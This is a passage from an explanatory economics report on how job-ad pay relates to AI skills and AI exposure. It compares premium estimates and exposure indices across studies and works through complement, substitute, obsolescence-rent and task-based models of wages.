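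The simpler comparisons also point to a smaller premium. Ads with two new skills linked to breakthrough patents offered about 8% more than ads without new skills, and ads with seven or more offered just over 12% more. These results support the claim that employers pay more for skills close to new technology, but they are hard to reconcile with a 62% premium for a single new skill.

### Why estimates of the AI-skill premium range from 62% to 1%

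Estimates of the AI-skill premium vary even more widely. The consulting firm PwC puts it at 62% and Lightcast at 28%. The Oxford group of Matthew Bone, Eugenia Ehlinger and Fabian Stephany estimated 23% for the UK, using a regression that also accounted for the degrees employers asked for. Their data covered more than 10 million ads from 2018 to mid-2024, according to INET Oxford's *Skill surge AI and green jobs outpacing traditional degrees*. Josten and colleagues cite another study, by Alekseeva and colleagues, which used US ads from 2010 to 2019.

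| Estimate | Data | Main controls | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | Job ads | None for the employer | 62% |
| Lightcast | Job ads | None for the employer | 28% |
| Oxford group | UK ads, 2018–24 | Education required | 23% |
| Stephany and Teutloff | US freelance projects, 2014–22 | Type of work, experience, year | 21% |
| Alekseeva and colleagues | US ads, 2010–19 | Same firm | 11% |
| Alekseeva and colleagues | US ads, 2010–19 | Same job title | 5% |
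| Rony | UK ads that mention computing skills, 2016–22 | Occupation, region | 9% |
| Koll and colleagues | US ads, 2020–24 | Firm, occupation, county, number of skills | 9% to build AI, 4% to use it |
| Koll and colleagues | US ads, 2020–24 | The same, with industry, occupation and county combined | 6% to build AI, 1% to use it |

Much of the range in these estimates comes from what the studies control for. AI jobs are concentrated in well-paid occupations, at high-paying employers and in expensive cities, which raises their simple average pay. In Koll and colleagues' data, controlling for the firm removed about a third of the premium for new skills in general, and controlling for the combination of industry, occupation and county removed nearly half of the rest. The estimates by Alekseeva and colleagues were less than half as large among ads with the same job title as among ads from the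 same firm.

The estimated AI premium also depends on which ads researchers compare AI ads with. Rony compared them only with other ads that mention computing skills, which paid about 7% more than the rest. If the 7% and 9% premiums multiply, an ad that asks for both computing and AI skills would pay roughly 17% more than an otherwise similar ad with neither (1.07 × 1.09 = 1.17). That is much closer to the Oxford group's 23%.

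Researchers also disagree about what counts as an AI skill. In Stephany and Teutloff's data, machine learning had a premium of 40% and TensorFlow, a tool for building AI models, 38%, while Python had 8%, C++ 7% and Java 5%. Their average of 21% covers these and other skills. It would have been 39% with only machine learning and TensorFlow, and about 7% with only the three programming languages.

The smaller estimates better measure what an employer pays for the skill itself, but they can be too low because controlling for the firm also removes any extra pay that results from AI specialists raising its productivity. The larger estimates measure how much more jobs that ask for AI skills pay than other jobs, so they are a poor guide to what a worker would gain by learning to use AI. For the New York invoice clerk on $67,500, a premium of 1.4% to 4% for using AI tools would be worth about $950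 to $2,700 a year, while PwC's 62% would be worth almost $42,000.

Even the smaller figures may be out of date. The ads Koll and colleagues studied end in 2024, when relatively few employers asked for experience with tools such as ChatGPT. If skills in using AI follow the pattern Josten and colleagues found for big data, their pay premium will fall as more applicants have them.

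## Do ads for work that AI can do pay more?

Occupations in which a language model could do more of the work, called more exposed occupations, pay more on average, although the most exposed pay less than the moderately exposed. Nearly all the evidence for this uses earned pay rather than posted pay and gives every job in an occupation the same exposure score. It can therefore show how pay differs between accountants and cleaners, but not whether accountant ads that list more tasks a language model could do offer higher salaries than other accountant ads.

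### Exposure and earned pay

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* compares Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure scores for 767 US occupations with the average wages workers in them earned in May 2021. More exposed occupations tended to pay more. The correlation between exposure and log pay is 0.42, so exposure accounts for about a sixth of the variation in log pay between occupations. The correlation rises to 0.49 when occupations are weighted by their number of workers, probably because some of the largest occupations have both low pay and little exposure. Among the 321 occupations that recent graduates enter, it is 0.38, or 0.49 when weighted by the number of graduates in each.

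Average exposure to AI rises with pay up to the second-highest-paid tenth of occupations, then dips slightly in the highest-paid tenth. A single correlation does not show this change in direction, which is much clearer when the occupations are grouped by exposure instead of pay.

| Exposure score | Workers (millions) | Median wage (2015 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 20.0 | $38,575 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 20.2 | $39,449 |
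| 0.2–0.3 | 14.1 | $44,003 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 18.0 | $55,411 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 18.3 | $75,302 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 24.1 | $70,271 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 9.9 | $51,503 |
| 0.7–1.0 | 6.1 | $54,510 |

Occupations with exposure scores of 0.4 to 0.5 pay nearly twice as much as the least exposed occupations. Above 0.6, pay falls to a little more than the median for all occupations, $50,070. These wages predate ChatGPT, so they show what employers paid for exposed work before most had access to a capable language model.

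Graduates in India also earn more in occupations more exposed to AI. In *The Privilege of Exposure*, Mishra (2026) scored exposure by occupation and used the government's 2025 labour force survey, which records what workers earn. The analysis covered about 45,800 graduates in regular salaried jobs and controlled for age, sex and district, among other things. Earnings were 20.0 log points (about 22%) higher for each standard deviation of exposure on an index by Edward Felten and colleagues, and 18.4 log points higher on Eloundou and colleagues' measure. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the average occupation.

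A third index, from the International Labour Organization (ILO), gave an estimate of only 4.7 log points, which was not statistically significant. The estimate is small because the relationship between exposure and pay bends here too. When Mishra allowed for a curve, the estimated difference in log pay from an occupation with average exposure was 0.189E − 0.090E², where E is exposure in standard deviations. The curve peaks at E = 0.189 / (2 × 0.090) = 1.05, where pay is about 10 log points higher than at average exposure. At the highest score in the sample, 2.78, pay is about 17 log points lower than at average exposure, though this figure is uncertain because it depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Mishra attributes the downturn to clerical occupations, which rank near the top of the ILO index.

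### Why older measures gave other answers

The best-known estimates from before language models instead rated low-paid workers the most exposed. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues correlated several exposure measures with the same official US data on earned pay by occupation. The measures include those of Felten and Eloundou, the ILO's index, and earlier ones by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and Michael Webb. Because the pay data are the same, the correlations differ almost entirely because of how each team defined and scored exposure.

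| Measure | What counts as exposed | Some of the most exposed occupations | Correlation with log pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Whole occupations that machines could take over within about two decades | Data entry keyers, tax preparers, telemarketers | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Tasks that raters judged suitable for machine learning | Concierges, mechanical drafters, brokerage clerks | −0.07 |
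| Webb | Tasks described in similar words to AI patents | Marine engineers, physicists, water treatment operators | 0.27 |
| ILO | Tasks that ChatGPT judged generative AI could automate | Data entry keyers, typists, billing clerks | 0.28 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks that a language model could halve the time for | Survey researchers, interpreters, writers | 0.42 |
| Felten and colleagues | Human abilities that overlap with what AI applications can do | Actuaries, budget analysts, genetic counsellors | 0.54 |

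Frey and Osborne asked machine-learning experts to label some occupations as automatable or not, then trained a model on those labels to classify the rest. They treated three kinds of work as hard to automate: perceiving and handling objects, being creative, and dealing with people. Many well-paid jobs need creativity or social skill, so the model gave them a low probability of automation. Generative AI has since made creative and social work easier to automate, but handling objects, which is common in low-paid work, remains hard to automate.

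Felten and colleagues measured how much jobs rely on abilities that AI shares, not whether a machine could replace the people doing them. They had experts rate progress in applications such as image recognition and language modelling, then linked those applications to human abilities such as inductive reasoning and oral comprehension. Jobs that depend heavily on reasoning and language score high on this index, and they tend to pay well. A job near the top of it could still be near the bottom of Frey and Osborne's index because their experts thought a machine couldn't do the whole job.

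The change of sign comes partly from the technology itself. *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (Özgül, Fregin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the earnings records of about 3 million German workers from 2012 to 2019. It used Webb's method, which compares the wording of patents with descriptions of occupational tasks, to score exposure to robots, software and AI separately. Exposure to robots fell sharply as pay rose, exposure to software was highest in the middle of the pay range, and exposure to AI was highest at the top. The workers, wages and scoring method were the same in all three comparisons, so the difference must come from what each technology does.

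Two measures of AI exposure can both rise with pay but disagree about which jobs are exposed. In the German data, AI exposure was highest in IT and manufacturing and low in business organisation, law and administration. Measures built for language models rate legal and financial work as highly exposed, so the New York firm's tax adviser would probably score high on those and low on Webb's. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) gives a correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's and Felten's measures.

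Schaal tried to measure exposure in a way that doesn't depend on what AI can do at a particular date. A language model scored about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on features that should make them easier or harder to automate in principle, such as how much training data exists and how much the work depends on know-how that people can't easily write down. The index also rises with pay and correlates at 0.72 with Eloundou's, but it isn't positively related to the indices that predate language models. The agreement with Eloundou's index supports the newer ranking of jobs, although both Schaal and Eloundou used language models as raters.

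Newer measures agree more on the direction of the relation between pay and AI exposure than on its steepness. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) compares the lowest-paid and highest-paid fifths of US workers, using official wages by occupation. On Eloundou's 2023 scores, average exposure was 0.18 in the lowest-paid fifth and 0.50 in the highest. Seven newer models then rescored the tasks with access to recent news, research and details of each occupation's working conditions.

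| Scores | Lowest-paid fifth | Highest-paid fifth | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | 0.177 | 0.498 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| New scores | 0.127 | 0.493 | 3.9 | 0.37 |
| New scores, fitted to use of Claude | 0.086 | 0.418 | 4.9 | 0.33 |

The ratio rose a good deal while the gap barely moved, so a report that well-paid workers are "five times as exposed" as low-paid ones could reflect the choice of scores. The last row gives more weight to the models whose ratings best matched how people use Anthropic's Claude. Mouchel and colleagues found that this weighting shifted exposure towards the occupations of Claude's users, which tend to pay more. An index fitted to AI use can therefore rise more steeply with pay partly because better-paid workers adopted AI sooner.

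The ranking of occupations also depends on how much weight is given to tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software. When these tasks counted half, the fitted index and Eloundou's ranked occupations similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but the correlation fell to 0.54 when they were not counted. Researchers who counted only direct exposure could therefore reach quite different estimates of how exposure relates to pay, depending on which index they used.

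### What else exposed occupations have in common

Exposed occupations differ from others in ways that affect pay whether or not AI can do the work. Researchers using job ads would normally control for much of this with occupation fixed effects. But when every job in an occupation has the same exposure score, the fixed effects absorb all the variation in exposure, so these studies have to control for the other differences one at a time.

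Henseke and colleagues found that British graduates' jobs ranked 25 percentile points higher in AI exposure, on average, than the jobs of workers whose highest qualification was from secondary school. Within detailed occupations, the gap was only 2.7 points. Graduates have more exposed jobs mostly because they enter different occupations, so a regression that omits education would include some of the pay that goes with a degree in its estimate of the premium for exposure.

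The first jobs of US graduates show how much such controls can matter. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* uses salaries that the data company Revelio Labs estimated from details such as job title, seniority, employer and location. These are not posted or earned pay, although Revelio trained its model partly on job ads. Among 2.7 million graduates, jobs that were one standard deviation more exposed to AI had log pay about 0.34 standard deviations higher, or roughly 16 log points. A regression on 1.3 million graduates controlled for degree, subject, university, state, industry, the average pay of the broad occupation group, and how often ads for the same job title offered home working. For jobs that began before ChatGPT, the estimated difference was 0.09 standard deviations, or roughly 4 log points.

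About three-quarters of the original relation disappears, though the comparison is rough because the two samples differ. The 4 log points may also be too low, because controlling for the occupation group's average pay may remove some of the pay for the tasks themselves.

The Indian results suggest that a degree alone can't explain the relation, because Mishra's earnings sample included only graduates and the premium was still about 20 log points. But Mishra did not control for subject or university, and a software developer with an engineering degree probably differs from a clerk with an arts degree in many ways besides how exposed their tasks are to AI.

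Mishra also found that graduates from India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, two officially recognised disadvantaged groups, worked in occupations less exposed to AI than upper-caste graduates in the same district did. The gaps were 0.24 to 0.27 standard deviations for Scheduled Castes and 0.31 to 0.37 for Scheduled Tribes. A quarter of Scheduled Caste graduates and a third of Scheduled Tribe graduates worked on farms or in elementary jobs such as construction labour, compared with 12% of upper-caste graduates. The main earnings estimates don't control for caste, so the exposure premium could partly reflect other advantages that upper-caste graduates have in the labour market.

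Henseke and colleagues used nine models to rate 44 work activities for exposure to AI. Reading and writing long documents were near the top, along with keeping up to date and applying new knowledge. Every model rated physical strength and stamina lowest. People who read and write long documents at work are mostly professionals and managers, which helps to explain why exposure rises with pay.

However, employers don't seem to pay especially well for writing itself, judging by the low pay of Danish workers who mainly wrote in Daly and colleagues' study. A tax adviser who writes long memos may be well paid for knowing what to put in them. Typists also write a lot, and the ILO index rates them among the most exposed workers. Jobs like typing could be one reason pay falls at the top of some exposure scales.

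Wang and colleagues found that US ads for senior jobs had higher AI exposure than ads for junior or intermediate ones. Senior jobs also pay more, so a regression of posted pay on exposure that left out seniority would attribute some of the higher pay for experience to exposure. Controlling for seniority would only partly solve this, because Lightcast marks an ad as senior or junior only if the title or text clearly says so and treats all the rest as intermediate.

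The overlap between AI exposure and remote work is the hardest to remove. Henseke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 across British occupations between exposure and the share of full-time workers who mainly worked from home. Most tasks that people can do on a laptop at home consist of reading, writing and talking, the tasks language models handle best. Only about a third of the variation in exposure (1 − 0.82² = 0.33) is independent of home working.

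With so little independent variation, small differences in the data can change the estimate a lot. If exposure, home working and log pay are all in standard deviations, the estimate for exposure after controlling for home working is:

(a − b × c) / (1 − c²)

Here a is the correlation of exposure with pay, b is the correlation of home working with pay, and c is the correlation of exposure with home working. If a is the US figure of 0.42, c is the British figure of 0.82, and b is assumed to be 0.40, the estimate is (0.42 − 0.40 × 0.82) / 0.33 = 0.28, about two-thirds of the 0.42 found without controlling for home working. If b is 0.50, the estimate falls to 0.03, and the premium for exposure almost disappears. Sampling error or a slightly different measure of home working could easily change b by that much.

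In the US graduate data, exposure and home working also overlap as predictors of pay. Before the regression included exposure, job titles that offered home working one standard deviation more often had log pay 0.074 standard deviations higher. The estimate fell to 0.044 when the regression included exposure and its interactions with other variables. The data can show that these jobs pay more, but they give only weak evidence about whether the higher pay goes with exposed tasks or with work that people can do at home.

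### Posted pay within an occupation

Advertised salaries may not vary with AI exposure in the same way as earned wages. In Batra and colleagues' US ads from 2012 to 2017, the log pay gap between the lowest-paid and highest-paid thirds of occupations was about two-thirds as large as in official wages (0.90 against 1.33). If pay differences by exposure were smaller in the same proportion, a difference of 20 log points in earned pay would be about 13 log points in those ads. Pay disclosure has changed since then, so the reduction could be smaller or larger in current ads.

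To find out whether ads for work that AI can do pay more within a single occupation, a researcher would need to score each ad's tasks separately and compare the stated pay in ads for the same occupation, place and employer. There appear to be no published estimates of this kind. Wang and colleagues scored ads individually but studied hiring rather than pay.

The closest evidence is Chen and colleagues' analysis of Chinese ads, in which exposure to AI rose steeply with posted pay among production workers but varied much less with pay among accountants. So the link between pay and exposure seems to depend on the occupation. These comparisons don't control for employer, city or required qualifications, and well-paid production jobs may well need more experience.

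Pay can rise with AI exposure between occupations but fall with it within an occupation. Suppose cleaning jobs pay $35,000 and have an exposure score of 0.05. The New York firm's tax ad scores 0.6 and offers $81,000, while its invoice-entry ad scores 0.8 and offers $67,500. The two accounting jobs average a score of 0.7 and pay of $74,250, so accounting is more exposed than cleaning and pays more than twice as much. But the more exposed of the two accounting jobs pays $13,500 less than the other. A study that gave both ads the occupation's average score of 0.7 would find only the positive relation between exposure and pay.

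## What a wage gradient can say about complements and substitutes

Occupations that are more exposed to AI tend to pay more, up to fairly high levels of exposure. This wage gradient alone can't show whether AI will complement or replace well-paid workers, and people use it to argue for both. Some argue that AI will complement them, because high pay is a sign of scarce skill and AI will help workers do more with it. Others argue that AI will replace them, because employers save most by automating the work that costs most.

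### The two arguments, premise by premise

| Premise | AI will complement these workers | AI will replace these workers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Exposed work pays well | Exposed work pays well |
| What the pay means | Few people can do the work | The work is expensive for employers |
| What AI does | It takes over the easier parts, or helps people with the harder ones | It does the work itself, well enough and for less money |
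| What employers do | They want more of these workers' time and pay more for it | They hire fewer people, or less skilled ones, and pay less |

There is good evidence that occupations more exposed to AI pay more, but little evidence that more exposed jobs pay more than other jobs in the same occupation. A wage gradient measures only this relationship between exposure and pay, not the other premises needed to conclude that AI complements or substitutes for work.

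The two readings of high pay are compatible. Few people can give good tax advice, so it is expensive. But some high pay has little to do with scarce skill and depends instead on the employer, the city or a licence that the law requires. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the level of expertise a job needs can depend on regulation as well as technology. For example, an AI system that gives excellent tax advice still can't sign a document reserved for licensed accountants.

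How AI affects the work depends on what the technology can do. Even a perfect estimate of the pay premium for tax advice would not show whether a language model can give that advice.

High pay does not necessarily attract automation. *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) assumes that employers automate a task when a machine does it at a lower cost per unit than a worker. The worker's cost per unit is the wage divided by output, so an analyst who earns twice as much as another and works twice as fast costs the same per unit.

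Suppose an analyst earns $80,000 a year, or about $40 an hour, and takes half an hour to summarise a document, so each summary costs $20. If an AI system can do it for $1, the employer saves $19. If the analyst earned half as much, the employer would still save $9 and would still automate the task. Higher pay increases the saving, but the difference in pay would change the employer's decision only if the AI system cost between $10 and $20 per summary.

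High pay may still influence which systems developers choose to build, but developers' incentives can favour lower-paid work in the theoretical model of *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026). People accept less money for work they find meaningful. If a machine takes the meaning out of a job, people will want more pay to do what remains, and the developer can charge more for the machine because the human alternative costs more.

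### What the two words mean formally

Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, define complements and substitutes with a standard production function:

Y = [αA<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)H<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Y is output, such as the number of reports an office produces. A is the technology it uses, H is human work, and α is the weight on technology, between 0 and 1. ρ, which is below 1, determines how easily technology and human work can replace each other. Economists usually convert it to the **elasticity of substitution**, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 2, a 1% rise in the cost of human work relative to technology leads the firm to raise its ratio of technology to human work by 2%.

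Technology and human work are **substitutes** if σ is above 1 and **complements** if it is below 1. Steele and Cruz's example of substitutes is translation software that replaces an interpreter at a public event. Their example of complements is an anaesthetist and the equipment that monitors the patient, since neither is much use without the other.

In their worked example, α is 0.5 and the office starts with 10 units each of technology and human work, which produce 10 reports. An AI upgrade then makes the technology twice as effective. Output rises to 13.3 reports if technology and human work are complements (σ = 0.5) and to 14.8 if they are close substitutes (σ = 5).

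Steele and Cruz use their formula only for output, but it also gives workers' pay if employers pay them what their last hour of work adds to output.

| | Before the upgrade | After, if complements | After, if substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports produced | 10 | 13.3 | 14.8 |
| Workers' share of output | 50% | 67% | 36% |
| Workers' total pay, measured in reports | 5.0 | 8.9 | 5.4 |

Pay rises in both cases, though much less when AI and human work are substitutes. In this formula, if the amount of human work is fixed, better technology never reduces what an extra hour of it adds to output. So AI can be a substitute in this technical sense without lowering workers' pay.

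Pay can fall for two other reasons. If every office produces more reports, the price of reports may drop. AI may also take over tasks that people used to do, which reduces 1 − α, the weight on human work. This second reason is closer to what most people mean when they say that AI will replace workers.

The salaries before the upgrade are the same whether workers and the technology are complements or substitutes, so a researcher could not work out σ from those salaries alone. That would take data on how pay or workers' share of output changed when the technology improved.

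### Output per worker and labour's share

A short identity is useful for thinking about such changes:

wage = output per worker × labour's share

The wage equals output per worker, measured in money, times labour's share, which is the fraction of that output that goes to the worker. This identity is true by definition. Economists add a theory of how AI changes the two parts, and Althoff and Reichardt derive the same expression from their model. When machines take over tasks, labour's share falls (the **displacement effect**). Because the machines do those tasks more cheaply, each remaining worker produces more (the **productivity effect**).

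If labour's share of output falls from 0.60 to 0.50, the wage rises only if output per worker rises by more than 20%. A 25% rise in output per worker raises the wage by 4% (1.25 × 0.50/0.60 = 1.04), while a 10% rise lowers it by 8% (1.10 × 0.50/0.60 = 0.92). An AI system that is only slightly cheaper than a person can therefore be worse for pay than one that is much cheaper, because it takes over the same tasks but adds less output.

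Prices matter too. If analysts produce 25% more reports but the price of a report falls by 10%, the value of their output rises by 12.5%, but their pay falls by 6%. Steele and Cruz connect this with Jevons paradox, the observation that people may use more of a resource when they can use it more efficiently. If clients order many more reports because they are cheaper, demand for analysts can grow even though each report takes less of their time.

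The analyst earns $80,000 in a job that is 60% exposed, and a porter earns $40,000 in a job that is 10% exposed. Their pay differs by $40,000 and their exposure by 50 percentage points, so the wage gradient is $8,000 for every ten points. At a labour share of 0.60, the analyst produces about $133,000 a year. AI then takes over some of the analyst's tasks and labour's share falls to 0.50, while the porter's job and pay stay the same.

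| | Analyst's output | Analyst's pay | Porter's pay | Gradient per ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $133,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 | $8,000 |
| After, output up 35% | $180,000 | $90,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| After, output up 5% | $140,000 | $70,000 | $40,000 | $6,000 |

The same $8,000 gradient comes before a $10,000 raise in one case and a $10,000 cut in the other. The gradient is positive in all three rows, and would stay positive as long as the analyst earned more than the porter. So finding higher pay in exposed jobs several years after AI arrived doesn't show that AI helped the people in them. The change in the gradient is more informative, provided the researcher compares the same kinds of job at both dates.

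### Which tasks are left

Autor and Thompson's comparison of two kinds of clerk shows that pay at one date can be a poor predictor of what follows. In 1980 inventory clerks earned about 9% more than accounting clerks ($14.30 an hour against $13.07, adjusted for inflation). By 2018 they earned 32% less ($12.43 against $18.17). Someone who took higher pay in 1980 as a sign that computers would complement a worker would have wrongly chosen the inventory clerks.

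According to *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), employment changed in the opposite direction to pay, falling by 32% among accounting clerks and rising by 175% among inventory clerks. Standard task models instead predict that if computers take over routine tasks in both jobs, the workers in both will be affected in much the same way.

Autor and Thompson's explanation has two parts:

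- **Expertise.** Some tasks need training or specialised knowledge, and others, such as greeting customers, need almost none. People with more expertise can do all the tasks that people with less can do, but not the reverse. Expertise therefore raises pay and also keeps other people out of the job.
- **Bundling.** Each worker in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't. An accounting clerk can't do only the easy ones and leave the rest to someone else.

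When a machine takes over the easy tasks in a job, the remaining work needs more expertise on average. Fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. Pay falls and employment rises when a machine takes over the expert tasks, because more people can do the job. Inventory clerks, for example, lost expert tasks such as flagging items priced below the government's support price, and were left with counting, stocking and weighing.

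To test this on 303 US occupations, Autor and Thompson measured expertise from the words in each task description. A word counts as more expert if it is rare in ordinary English and appears mostly in one field, as many engineering and plumbing terms do. They then compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained.

Between 1980 and 2018, relative pay fell in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones, and rose in those that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones. Employment moved in the opposite direction. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew and paid more, while those that lost tasks shrank but didn't pay less.

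Rising pay might have changed how officials described a job. To reduce this problem, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if all its 1977 routine tasks disappeared. This calculation used only the old task lists, and it also predicted which occupations' pay would rise or fall. The evidence is fairly strong for computers, although the wording of a task is an imperfect guide to how hard it is, because a well-paid profession may simply have more jargon.

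An AI exposure score doesn't show whether AI can do the expert or the routine parts of a job. If the analyst's job is 60% exposed because AI can format data and write routine summaries, the remaining work is harder and pay may rise. If it is 60% exposed because AI can interpret the data, the analyst is left to collect files and book meetings, and pay may fall. The same task can also be routine in one job and skilled in another. Invoice entry is a chore for the New York firm's tax adviser, but it may be most of an invoice clerk's expertise.

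### When pay rises because a job looks doomed

*The unexpected sign that AI may soon take your job*, a *Fortune* article (MacLellan, 2024), reported that pay had risen in past occupations shortly before technology wiped them out. Its source is *Obsolescence Rents*, a working paper (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023) about American teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons before motor trucks replaced them.

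The argument is that young people will enter a threatened job only if it pays them extra. Suppose a young person chooses an occupation for two periods and could earn $50,000 in each period elsewhere. Wagon driving has a 20% chance of collapsing before the second period, in which case it will pay only $30,000 in that period. To be worth as much as the alternative, wagon driving has to pay about $52,200 per period unless it collapses (52.2 + 0.8 × 52.2 + 0.2 × 30 = 100, in thousands). Cavounidis and colleagues call the extra $2,200 an **obsolescence rent**. Older workers need less extra pay because they may retire before the collapse, so the workforce gets older as it shrinks.

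In the 2024 version of the paper, Cavounidis and colleagues date the period of dread from about 1910, when it was clear that trucks were coming, to 1919. The number of teamsters fell from about 422,000 in 1910 to 351,000 in 1920 and 178,000 in 1930. Their union pay rates in five large cities rose by about 8% relative to similar trades from 1913–16 to 1919, then dropped by about 20% in one year.

The pay evidence is suggestive at best. The 8% rise is only marginally significant and began in 1917, when the United States entered the First World War. Cavounidis and colleagues acknowledge that the war could have increased demand for haulage, but rail freight was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920 apart from a dip in 1919. The ages of new teamsters are better evidence. Young men were about a third less likely to become teamsters between 1910 and 1920 than in the previous decade, while the oldest workers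 were more likely to. A wartime boom would probably have attracted both groups.

A similar pattern appeared in 301 US occupations from 2005 to 2019, based on Frey and Osborne's estimates of how likely each job was to be computerised. Compared with an occupation rated at no risk, one rated certain to be computerised had earnings growth about 0.4 percentage points a year faster and employment growth about 3.5 points slower. Its workforce also aged faster.

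However, Autor and Thompson's theory also predicts rising pay and falling employment in occupations that lose their easy tasks. Accounting clerks fit both explanations. An ageing workforce suggests obsolescence rents, but employers who need more expertise might also hire older, more experienced people.

The *Fortune* headline presents higher pay as a sign that AI may soon take your job, which goes beyond the study. Pay can rise because an occupation is threatened, but it also rises for many other reasons. Cavounidis warned in the article against judging an occupation's health from its wages, and added that workers in a threatened occupation would not get this extra pay if AI took jobs very quickly.

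Researchers who study job ads risk making the opposite mistake. If students avoid accounting because they expect AI to do it, accounting firms will have to advertise higher salaries. The pay premium for work exposed to AI would grow, and a researcher could easily take this as evidence that AI complements accountants.

### Pay in jobs that already involve AI

Some researchers instead label certain skills as complements or substitutes and compare the pay that goes with them. In *Complement or substitute?*, Mäkelä, Bone and colleagues (2024) used earlier research to classify seven groups of skills, such as analytical thinking and resilience, as complementary to AI, and four, such as customer service, as substitutable. They then looked at US ads from 2018 to 2024 that asked for at least one AI skill, which they call AI roles. Their pay estimates use 9,990 of these ads and control for experience,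 education, year, region, industry and occupation.

| Skill group in the ad | Label | Posted pay compared with other AI roles |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Complementary | +5 log points |
| Ethics | Complementary | +1 (not significant) |
| Working with others | Complementary | 0 |
| Technical proficiency | Complementary | −3 (not significant) |
| Analytical thinking | Complementary | −4 |
| Self-efficiency | Complementary | −6 |
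| Digital literacy | Complementary | −11 |
| **Any complementary skill** | | **−4** |
| Summary and reporting | Substitutable | 0 |
| Language and text review | Substitutable | −7 |
| Office and financial administration | Substitutable | −9 |
| Customer service | Substitutable | −10 |
| **Any substitutable skill** | | **−9** |

The paper's abstract refers to "meaningful wage premiums" for complementary skills, but only resilience has one in these estimates. AI roles asking for any complementary skill paid about 4% less than those asking for none. The penalty was larger for substitutable skills, which fits the theory that AI lowers their value.

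The wage gradient could also arise simply because some phrases appear mostly in ads for less senior jobs. In the wider sample of ads, nearly all mentions of digital literacy use the phrase "computer literacy", which an employer has no reason to write when hiring a machine-learning engineer. Customer service also paid badly long before language models existed. The estimates don't compare pay before and after employers adopted AI, and they can't test the complement and substitute labels, because Mäkelä and colleagues assigned those in advance.

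Steele and Cruz used records of what people do with AI rather than job ads. Among occupations that use Anthropic's Claude heavily, those where workers mostly use it as a helper pay modestly more than those where workers mostly delegate whole tasks to it. This might mean that using AI as a helper makes people more valuable, but it is just as likely that well-paid work involves more judgement, so people check and revise what the model produces. They warn that the pattern may change with the habits each field adopts. A tax adviser who edits Claude's drafts today may delegate the whole memo next year, with no change in salary.

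### Winners and losers in the same job

Two people with the same title and salary can also fare very differently. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) model each occupation as a set of weighted tasks and each worker as having a separate skill level for each task. The logarithm of a worker's pay is a base amount for the occupation plus the weighted average of the worker's skills. When AI takes over a task, that task's weight drops to zero and the other weights grow in proportion.

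Suppose an analyst's job is 40% processing information and 60% advising clients. Ana and Ben both earn $80,000, but Ana is excellent at processing information and average at advising clients, while Ben is the reverse.

| | Skill at processing information | Skill at advising clients | Log pay above base, before AI | Log pay above base, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.00 = 0.20 | 0.00 |
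| Ben | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.20 | 0.30 |

If AI takes over all the information processing, Ana's pay falls to about $65,500 and Ben's rises to about $88,400. Any displacement or productivity effect on the whole occupation would be added to these changes and would be the same for both. An ad for their job would have shown one salary and one exposure score, which would not distinguish Ana from Ben.

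Economists can't directly observe people's skill at each task, so Freund and Mann inferred the range of skills from the wages and job choices of people in a long-running US survey. For example, if someone has worked as both a software engineer and an economist, the first job reveals their coding skill, and their wage as an economist then indicates how well they write. Freund and Mann sorted about 19,000 O\*NET tasks into 38 groups and assumed that AI automates the share of each group that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as fully automatable.

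In the 2026 version, Freund and Mann project that moderate exposure raises pay on average because people can concentrate on what they do best, while high exposure lowers it because AI takes over those tasks. People tend to choose jobs that suit their strengths, so many in highly exposed office jobs are there because they are good at processing information. They also project that the return to social skills rises and the return to analytical skills falls, and that low earners gain more than high earners because analytical skills are more common among high earners.

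In the 2025 version, the largest losses are mainly among people who leave highly exposed jobs. In the 2026 version, which also lets the price of each occupation's output adjust, the largest gains and losses are both among people who stay. Those who lose stay because AI also lowers what they could earn in the jobs they would be most likely to move to.

These projections assume a certain level of automation and use ratings from the early days of ChatGPT. AI can now do much more, which in the model would move more jobs from moderate exposure, where pay tends to rise, to high exposure, where it tends to fall.

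Althoff and Reichardt also project that AI will narrow the pay gap, but for a different reason. In their model, AI can automate a task, make people faster at it, or simplify it so that it needs less skill. Automation and faster work raise average pay but hardly change relative pay. Simplification accounts for most of the narrowing because it lets less skilled workers compete for jobs that were out of reach. With moderate AI progress, the ratio of pay at the 90th percentile to pay at the 10th falls by 24%, and average pay rises by 28%.

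Those figures assume that everyone adopts AI. When Althoff and Reichardt allow for the fact that less skilled workers have been slower to use it, the ratio still falls by 15%, instead of 24%, but the rise in average pay shrinks to just 0.3%.

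## How advertised pay in exposed jobs has moved since 2022

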